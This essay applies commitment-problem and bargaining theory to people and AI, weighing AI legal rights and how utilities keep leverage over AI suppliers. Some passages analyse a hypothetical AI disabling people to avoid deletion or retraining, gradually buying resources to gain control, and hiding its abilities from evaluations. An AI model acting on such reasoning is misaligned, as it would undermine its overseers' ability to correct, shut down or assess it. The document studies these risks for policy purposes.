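Suppose people have to decide whether to let AI development continue. The other side could be the companies that own the AI or, more speculatively, AI systems with aims of their own, and the calculation is the same in both cases.

| Choice | People get | The other side gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Continue without a binding promise | 50 | 150 | 200 |
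| Continue with a binding promise of 80 | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Both sides prefer the last row to stopping. But once development has continued, people can no longer stop it, and the other side gains 30 by breaking its promise and leaving them with 50. People can foresee this, so they stop development, and the extra 100 is lost.

A payment in advance would solve the problem. If the other side gave people 15 now and could not take it back, people would end up with 65 by continuing, which is better than 60. A rich AI company could afford that, but an AI system that owned nothing could not.

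### How large a shift it takes

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when such payments are too small. The rising side can offer at most what it has today plus what it will still have reason to hand over later. If the declining side could get more by acting now, no agreement will hold. This happens when one side's power grows more in a single period than the two sides together would gain by avoiding a fight.

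Suppose fighting destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, they fight when:

Δ(1 − d) > d

If fighting destroys 20%, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half, no increase is enough, because it would have to exceed 100 points. A slower shift can also be easier to manage, since the rising side can compensate the other side in stages while the other side is still able to act.

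Sometimes a concession itself shifts power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more. The refusal led to a war that both governments had wanted to avoid.

Later work by Fearon, which Powell discusses, found that a series of small concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. A sudden, large shift is more dangerous. A utility might lose little leverage over its AI supplier when the first few dispatchers retire, but a great deal when the next retirement leaves it unable to staff a night shift. A utility that foresaw this might turn down a useful AI system because it did not trust the supplier's promises about later prices.

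### When people halt AI that could have helped them

Mohseni adds this problem to the model in which people and AI bargain as two parties. The two sides make a first deal, and people then decide whether to halt the move to more capable and independent AI. If people halt it, the first deal stays in force; otherwise, the two sides bargain again after the AI's position has improved.

People halt whenever the second deal would leave them worse off than the first. If they would halt at one level of AI independence or bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level that still allowed a deal. But if the AI could commit in advance to a later share, they would halt only when no later division could make one side better off without hurting the other.

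In Mohseni's example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100, and resources become more than three times as productive in people's hands. If the AI cares nothing for people, the first deal gives people about 62% of all resources, but they would need only about 19% in the second deal to be equally well off. Mohseni tested combinations of the AI's later independence and bargaining power, each ranging from none to complete. In 65% of these combinations, people halted even though both sides could have gained from continuing. This percentage is not a forecast, since it only counts the combinations tested.

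A moderately aligned AI, which put a weight of 0.8 on people's welfare, made these halts more common, raising the figure to 86%. Such an AI gives people all the resources in the first deal, when it can do little with them itself, so people have more to lose by continuing. Once it is fifty times as capable, the same weight no longer makes it so generous. The wasteful halts disappeared only once the weight passed about 0.995, though these values depend on the model's units. Good treatment by a weak AI would therefore be poor evidence of how it would treat people once it was strong.

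Mohseni also finds that a rule that halts AI on capability alone gives capable systems a reason to appear weaker than they are.

### Why people and AI might fight

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues, in Mohseni's summary, that hidden information and commitment problems are both unusually likely between people and AI. Hidden information might be a particular problem because governments can draw on centuries of wars to judge another state's strength, but nobody has experience of a conflict with AI. Commitment problems might be too, because software can improve and multiply far more quickly than a population or an army, so power could shift much faster than it does between states. This argument is about possible future systems and relies on an analogy with states.

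In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related argument about the law. They consider AI systems that can plan strategically, have goals that partly conflict with people's, and are strong enough to resist people but not certain to win. The law treats such a system as its owner's property, so the owner may delete or retrain it, and would want to if a better-aligned replacement were available. A system that foresaw this would have a reason to disable people first.

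They represent the situation with invented payoffs. For people, "attacking" means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it.

| | People attack | People hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI holds back** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game. For example, if a failed attack hurt the attacker enough, attacking might not always be the best choice.

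A promise by people not to delete the AI would not be enough either. Keeping it would require them to give something up, so the AI might expect them to break it, especially if they thought the AI would soon overtake them. A contract not to fight would be no better, because if either side broke it and won, there might be no court left and nobody to bring a case.

### Many small trades instead of one large promise

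Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. An AI could then design a vaccine, for instance, in return for computing power to use as it liked, and courts could enforce a contract of that size.

Suppose each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful surprise attack. An attack would end the trade, so both do better by continuing. The trade lasts only if neither side knows when it will end. If they knew which exchange would be the last, each would plan to attack just before it. Expecting this of each other, both would want to attack earlier still, and the same reasoning would repeat until there was no trade at all.

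Each side also has to trust the other not to attack, because the worst outcome is to be attacked while trading peacefully. If continued trade were worth 6,000 to each, holding back would make sense only if the other side was more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade were worth 10,000, a likelihood of about 17% would be enough. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by showing AI systems that people intended to trade.

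The evidence comes from conflicts between people. In one experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In all these cases, each side could still gain from dealing with the other.

Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal would not work on an AI that needed nothing from people and risked nothing by attacking them. Even a less powerful AI would be dangerous if human work became worthless to it. It might keep buying resources from people for a while, but after that it would have no reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep people useful for a long time, but they accept that it might not, for example if AI and people competed for scarce energy.

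### Would trade survive a shift in power?

The fact that trade makes both sides richer does not show that it avoids the usual problem of a rising power, although Salib and Goldstein argue that it does. In the two-period example, continuing doubles the total, but people still stop because they cannot count on getting their share.

Extending one of their examples shows this. They imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 40% of the resources to each side, and a peaceful deal can divide the 20% that war would have destroyed. Now suppose the AI's chance of winning will soon rise to 90%. Fighting will then be worth 72% to the AI, so no peaceful deal will give people more than 28%. If people care enough about the future, they will prefer to fight now for an expected 40%, even though a peaceful deal is possible both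 now and later.

The total from 1,667 exchanges also depends on later exchanges keeping their value. Salib and Goldstein write that if the parties valued later gains less, cooperation would generally just need more exchanges. But if each exchange were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an infinite number would add up to only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking. The expected total is the same if there is a 0.1% chance after each exchange that the AI will stop needing people. Forecasts of when AI will become independent could therefore affect people's decisions well before that happens. An attack would be safer for the AI later, so it could wait, and people would have more reason to act first.

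Rights might even speed up the loss of human leverage. People now own the computers that AI runs on, and the vaccine deal would give the AI control over some of that computing power. Like Finland's islands, computing power strengthens whoever receives it in the next negotiation. With money of its own, the AI could also buy chips, pay for research to make itself more capable, or acquire weapons and political influence.

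Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI strong enough to win might still not attack, because trade may be worth more to it. They also argue that an AI that needed only money to become dangerous could probably get it without legal rights, by persuading people to help or by copying itself elsewhere. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so the law could punish it for using its wealth to become more dangerous.

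These replies address a sudden attack better than a gradual, lawful loss of control. An AI could buy land, power plants and chip factories at fair prices until people had little left that it needed. No seller would have acted unreasonably, and the AI would have broken no contract. A law against an AI becoming more dangerous would have to distinguish buying a power plant to run more computers from buying one to gain leverage, even though a single purchase might do both.

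Developers might not want to build AI systems with these rights anyway. In a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *44*, Salib discussed whether companies could build such systems profitably. A company that did not own its AI's time or earnings would have less reason to pay for training it. The law could let the company keep a share of the earnings, but the larger that share, the less the AI would gain from trading peacefully.

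### What could bind the stronger side?

A court can make an AI supplier keep an agreement as long as the government is stronger than the company. A utility could sign a contract that limits the supplier's prices until well after the utility's dispatchers have retired, and the supplier would remain bound by it even as its leverage grew. The supplier could still use that leverage on anything the contract doesn't cover. A court would also need some way to enforce its judgment against a very capable AI system.

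The stronger side could also leave assets as security. In the two-period example, it gains 30 by breaking its promise, so it would keep the promise if it stood to lose a deposit worth more than 30. An AI supplier might leave a working copy of its dispatch system with an independent firm, which would give the copy to the utility if the supplier broke their agreement. An AI system's deposit would have to remain valuable to the system and out of its reach as it became more capable. If the gain from breaking the promise grew tenfold, to 300, a deposit worth 35 would no longer deter it.

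Fearon describes a related practice in which European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make gains too, so that the rivals had less reason to attack. An AI company could similarly leave some of the computing power it needed under government control.

He also points out that the declining side could solve the problem by committing to fight later instead of accepting worse terms. For people, that would mean being ready to shut AI down later, whatever the harm. That threat would become less believable as hospitals and power grids relied more on AI.

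Developers might instead build the constraint into the AI, through its training or its hardware. Mohseni warns that any commitment device has to bind a party that may later outthink whoever enforces it. The constraint would also have to carry over to new versions, since the system that makes a promise may be retired before it has to keep it. And people would need to be able to check that the constraint worked, because otherwise they would still have reason to halt development, even if it was sound.

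Mohseni recommends building such devices while people can still halt the transition, because the AI would have more bargaining power over the terms of any later one. In the two-period example, people who can still stop have a fallback of 60, so a binding deal that split the extra 100 equally would give them 110. After development has continued, they can get only 50. But an early agreement has to rely on today's methods of checking and enforcing it, which may not be good enough.

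It also helps people only if they can really stop. If one country halted development while others carried on, stopping might be worth 30 to its people instead of 60. Continuing would then be better for them, since it is worth 50 even without a promise, so the other side would have no reason to offer one.

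## What can institutions do to keep their leverage?

People can demand a binding promise only while they have something to fall back on, and the same is true of a utility renewing its AI contract. In Emerson's theory, the weaker party can improve its position by needing the resource less, finding other sources, giving the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, or forming a coalition that leaves the stronger party nobody else to deal with. An institution that relies on AI can take steps of all four kinds.

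| Way of rebalancing | What an institution can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Need the resource less | Keep staff who can do the work, hold drills, limit what the AI controls | Wages and slower work |
| Find other sources | Prepare a second supplier, portable data or a downloaded model | Testing and maintaining systems that are mostly idle |
| Give the stronger party something it values | Offer a long contract, data or prestige in return for protective terms | Ties that are harder to leave |
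| Form a coalition | Buy jointly, or jointly control something the supplier needs | Less freedom for each member |

### Keeping people who can do the work

A utility depends less on AI dispatch if its own people can do the job. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, recommends that governments maintain a reserve for essential occupations by training people, recording what experts know and helping workers keep their skills. Many US government systems still run on COBOL, a programming language that few newcomers learn. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running.

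A workforce can also shrink before employers dismiss anyone, because students avoid training for jobs they expect AI to take. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Ten years later, Price notes that this advice looks premature.

A reserve crew can be much smaller than the old workforce. The utility that dismissed its dispatchers to save $10 million a year was left with $50 million a year after renewal. It could instead have spent $4 million a year on a small crow able to run the grid during a dispute. If that raised the value of its fallback from $10 million to $50 million after wages, and it split the surplus equally with the supplier, it would receive $68 million. The crew would leave it $18 million a year better off even if no dispute happened. The supplier would get $38 million instead of $60 million, so it might well offer a discount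 to customers who automate completely.

The crew improves the utility's terms only if it can run the grid without the AI and the supplier believes that it can. To test the crew and give the supplier evidence, the utility can hold drills in which the AI only observes for a shift, and record how long the dispatchers need to take over and what they have to leave undone. The first drill could be in a simulator, the next on a quiet night, and a later one on a busy weekday. A two-hour drill would not show whether the same people could run the grid for three weeks.

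Drills cost money, and a mistake during one could cause the outage it is meant to prevent. But without drills, an institution may not notice that its staff have lost the skills the drills test. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* warns of an "institutional mirage", in which AI appears well governed on paper but the safeguards rely on staff and infrastructure that are often the first to fail under stress.

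Service usually gets worse even when a fallback works. When Delta's automated system for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed on the Sunday before Thanksgiving in 2026, crews used manual workarounds and more than 1,000 flights were delayed, according to *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026).

Neely also cites a model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which tasks depend heavily on one another. If tasks worth 1% of the economy become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1%. If they become ten times less productive, output at first falls by 68%. A standard production formula gives the same results:

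output = [0.99 + 0.01 × m^(−4)]^(−1/4)

Here m is the productivity of the affected tasks, and output is 1 when m is 1. When m falls to 0.1, output falls to about 0.32, a loss of about 68%. The exponents reflect how hard it is for other work to make up for the failed tasks. If this were easier, with both exponents equal to −1, the same fall in m would reduce output by only 8%. Having people who can take over the failed tasks makes a failure more like this milder case.

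An institution can also limit what it hands to AI. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue for "bounded autonomy" in critical infrastructure because AI designed for ordinary uncertainty performs poorly when failures spread from one system to another. They describe four levels of human oversight and match them to industries based on how complex and risky the work is and how serious a failure would be.

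### Official rules and ordered shutdowns

Most American guidance on this subject is voluntary. US security agencies and their counterparts in six allied countries have published advice on AI in operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. Utility Dive reports that the advice covers understanding the risks, considering whether AI is needed, governing the models, and building in fail-safes. NIST, the US standards agency, has also proposed a version of its voluntary AI risk framework for critical infrastructure.

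The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas or water, and requires that people be able to stop it safely. But it is much harder for people to take over an AI operator's work than to stop it.

Grid rules are a better model for manual fallback. North American reliability standards require major control centres to have a backup that can take over within two hours, and to test it every year. But a backup that uses the same AI does not protect against that AI's failure. A regulator could fix this by requiring a test with the AI switched off.

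Institutions may also have to prepare for a government-ordered shutdown of AI systems. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) describes three bills introduced in Congress between July and September 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act covers slowing, suspending or shutting down dangerous systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST develop standards for controlling AI agents, and the third bill is the AI Emergency Button Act. McEachran advises organisations to have a plan, because a shutdown could disrupt work around the world.

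That plan should differ from one for a dispute with a supplier. Every customer of the affected model would lose it at once, and rival suppliers might not have enough computing power for all of them. The order might also cover the rivals' models, in which case staff who can work without AI would be more useful than a contract with a second supplier. Since the government might only slow a system down, a hospital should also decide in advance which uses to give up first, perhaps dropping automatic note-taking before the software that monitors patients for deterioration.

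### Preparing another supplier

How much a second supplier helps the utility depends on how soon it could take over. A supplier that would need a year to install its system gives the utility an outside option, which affects the price only if leaving would beat the current deal. If the supplier's system already runs alongside the main one, without controlling anything, it can take over during a dispute. That improves the utility's disagreement point (how well it fares while the dispute lasts), much as a working crew does. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, it had only a supplier of the slower kind.

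Keeping a second system ready means paying for licences, testing every update twice and training staff on both. The utility also needs records that another supplier can use, including its operating data in an exportable format and a full description of what the system must do. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, describes software development in which AI agents build a program from a written specification and check the result against it. A utility that owned such a specification and its tests could give them to a rival's agents. It would still need engineers who could tell whether the specification was right, which is the knowledge the accounting firm had lost.

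An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, protects the utility in a different way, because the developer cannot withdraw a copy that the utility already runs on its own computers. The copy may be less capable than the best commercial systems, and the utility has to maintain it, but it may be good enough as a fallback.

Customers sometimes leave when a supplier's position changes. *Resource Dependence Dynamics* studied mergers between advertising agencies and found that clients the agencies shared reacted to the mergers. The researchers had predicted that these clients would withdraw, depending partly on their alternatives. A utility with two AI suppliers faces a similar risk, since the two could merge.

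### Would the suppliers fail together?

Two companies' systems may share a cloud provider, training data or a weakness. Whether that matters depends on what the institution wants protection from.

| Threat | What needs to differ |
|---|---|
| A price rise or refusal to supply | Who owns the suppliers |
| A data-centre outage | Data centre, cloud provider and network connection |
| The same mistake in unusual conditions | Training data and methods, or the type of software |
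| A government shutdown order | Whether the order covers both systems |

Rival AI vendors that rent computers from the same cloud company can still compete on price, which gives customers bargaining leverage. But they offer little protection against an outage at that company. Suppose two vendors' systems are each down 1% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would be down at once 0.01% of the time. If a fifth of each system's downtime came from the shared cloud company, both would be down about 0.2% of the time, or 20 times as often.

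An institution can test for shared mistakes, which are harder to see in a contract, by running both systems through the same 1,000 simulated emergencies. If each system fails 50 and the failures are unrelated, only two or three emergencies should defeat both. If 30 defeat both, the second system adds little safety. A simple program with fixed rules might then be a better backup than another advanced model, even if it ran the grid less efficiently.

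### Giving the supplier something it values

Emerson thought that groups keep their most valued members by giving them status, since many people value prestige highly and it is easy to give. A utility could let its AI supplier advertise their partnership or be the first to test new systems on its grid. It could also offer a long contract, or records of rare faults that other customers can't supply.

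In return, it could ask for a price limit, help with moving to a rival, or a copy of its tuned system to run during a dispute. It should also ask for early notice of any withdrawal, because 90 days is not much use if retraining dispatchers takes two years.

A continuing flow of new fault records gives the utility more lasting leverage than handing over ten years of past records. Once the supplier has those records, the utility cannot withhold them, and the supplier can use them to win other customers. Offering the supplier a board seat would probably not work well. Davis and Cobb report that executives came to see this as a bad way to win over a supplier, because directors owe their loyalty to the company whose board they sit on.

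### Why the stronger side resists being bound

A supplier that already has more leverage may refuse protective terms, and research on company mergers helps explain why. Casciaro and Piskorski found that mutual dependence encouraged mergers, the most binding arrangement two firms can make, while power imbalance discouraged them.

As Gulati and Sytch explain the argument, both conditions give the weaker firm a reason to want a merger, but high mutual dependence also helps it overcome the stronger firm's resistance. The stronger firm would lose its advantage by merging, but when it also needs the weaker firm, it has something to gain from securing the relationship.

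Part of this result has a competing explanation. Ahern and Harford (2014) also found more mergers between industries with strong customer-supplier ties, even after allowing for differences in size, valuation and concentration. They attribute this to the costs of dealing through the market, including hold-up. These costs explain why firms that need each other merge better than they explain why unequal power would make mergers rarer.

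A contract is less binding than a merger, but the same reasoning suggests that a utility should negotiate its protections before it loses its dispatchers. A supplier may accept these protections if it has spent heavily on adapting its system and has few other customers, but it has little reason to if it serves fifty other utilities.

An institution can reduce a power imbalance by changing either side's dependence, but the choice affects how much the two depend on each other overall. Suppose the utility's dependence is 9 out of 10 and the supplier's is 1. The utility could cut its own to 5 by keeping a crew, or raise the supplier's to 5 by becoming a much larger customer. Either would reduce the power imbalance (the difference between the two scores) from 8 to 4. But mutual dependence (their sum) would fall from 10 to 6 in the first case and rise to 14 in the second.

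The more an institution and its AI supplier depend on each other, the more willing the supplier should be to cooperate, accept binding terms and adapt its system to the institution, but the more damage a break between them would do. A utility whose failure would cause blackouts should probably reduce its own dependence first. It could then reassure the supplier by guaranteeing it most of the work for ten years, while keeping the right to hold drills and maintain a standby system.

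### Buying together

Emerson distinguishes forming a coalition from finding another partner. If many home builders depend on one lender, a second lender reduces the first one's power. If the builders instead negotiate as a group, their own power increases, because the lender has no other borrowers. Utilities that bought AI jointly would be in a similar position, because the supplier could no longer easily afford to lose one of them.

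The evidence for joint purchasing is indirect. *Horizontal acquisitions and buying power* (2011) found that when companies in the same industry merged, the suppliers that depended on them charged lower prices. Prices fell most among suppliers in concentrated industries and those protected from new competitors, which describes the leading AI companies fairly well. But merged companies act as one, whereas a supplier can break up a purchasing group by offering one member a private discount. Competition law may also limit what the members can agree. If they all buy the same system, a failure in that system affects every member.

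A group can also gain leverage by agreeing on what its members will refuse. Emerson gives the example of a university dean who can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the other staff support the demand. If the dean told the lecturer to polish the dean's car, the staff would side with the lecturer. Utilities could likewise agree to refuse contracts that let a supplier withdraw without notice. The whole group would then oppose any supplier that insisted on such a contract.

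### Mohseni's advice on people and AI

Mohseni makes six recommendations for how humanity should deal with AI systems that act on their own preferences. The recommendations come from a model, and some rely on its assumptions more than others do.

| Recommendation | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Track how much of AI's labour, chips and power still requires people | AI might become independent of people |
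| Preserve people's ability to impose costs on AI | Those costs can stay large relative to what AI produces |
| Build commitment devices while people can still halt the transition | AI's bargaining power will grow |
| Do not base a halt on capability alone | Capable AI systems want to continue and can hide their abilities |
| Make the expected penalty for misaligned variants at least match what aligned ones leave people, and use outside monitors | Variants that keep more resources spread faster |
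| Ask who benefits from control of computing | Suppliers without a chokepoint compete away their gains |

Tracking dependence and asking who controls computing make sense even if AI remains a tool, because both would also show which companies and governments are gaining leverage. The advice on penalties depends most on a contested assumption, because developers currently choose which models to copy.

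The advice against halting on capability alone depends on what an AI system would gain by hiding its abilities. Let V be what continuing is worth to the system, and η the chance that an evaluation detects the concealment. In the model, a highly capable system hides its abilities if the burden of doing so is less than (1 − η)V. If V is 10, that threshold is 6 when evaluators catch 40% of attempts and 1 when they catch 90%. An aligned system has the same incentive, so concealment would not prove that a system was misaligned. The result also requires that highly capable systems are not too common.

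People's leverage over AI systems depends partly on whether hospitals and utilities can manage without them. Drills in working without AI would make little difference if only one hospital ran them, but they might if thousands of institutions did.

### Can institutions afford spare capacity?

An institution that pays for a reserve has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. The rival can charge less, and may take the institution's customers before the reserve is needed. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* describes competitive pressure as one reason infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than oversight can keep up.

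Companies sometimes pay a lot for alternative suppliers. Yanru Han studied US mergers from 2007 to 2020 and found that firms in unrelated industries were more likely to merge if they imported similar goods. These deals let the buyer diversify its suppliers, and the pattern was stronger when firms perceived more supply risk. At the national level, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of a competitive AI strategy.

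A company has too little reason to protect people outside it. A blackout costs a utility some sales, but its customers may lose a day's work or a freezer full of food, so the utility tends to spend less on a reserve than they would want. Regulation can correct this if it applies to all competitors and inspectors test whether the reserve works. Regulation is less effective when rivals operate abroad under looser rules.

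Many electric utilities have no local competitors, and a regulator decides which costs they can pass on to customers. The main obstacle to keeping human dispatchers at these utilities may be that the regulator sees forty people watching a machine as waste. The regulator could remove that obstacle by letting the utility charge customers for a small crew, on condition that the crew passes an annual drill.

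Some support for stronger measures comes from industry. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration include stronger basic cybersecurity and wider use of AI to defend industrial systems. The coalition also wants the government to make keeping services running a central aim of AI security policy.

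Pendleton and colleagues recommend that governments and businesses apply lessons from earlier risky technologies to AI in infrastructure now, before changing course becomes too difficult and expensive. They think the AI boom is strong enough to bear the cost. A utility that still employs its forty dispatchers could meet a rule requiring manual drills by setting aside a few shifts a year. If the rule came after they had retired, the utility would have to recruit and train a new crew before it could hold its first drill.
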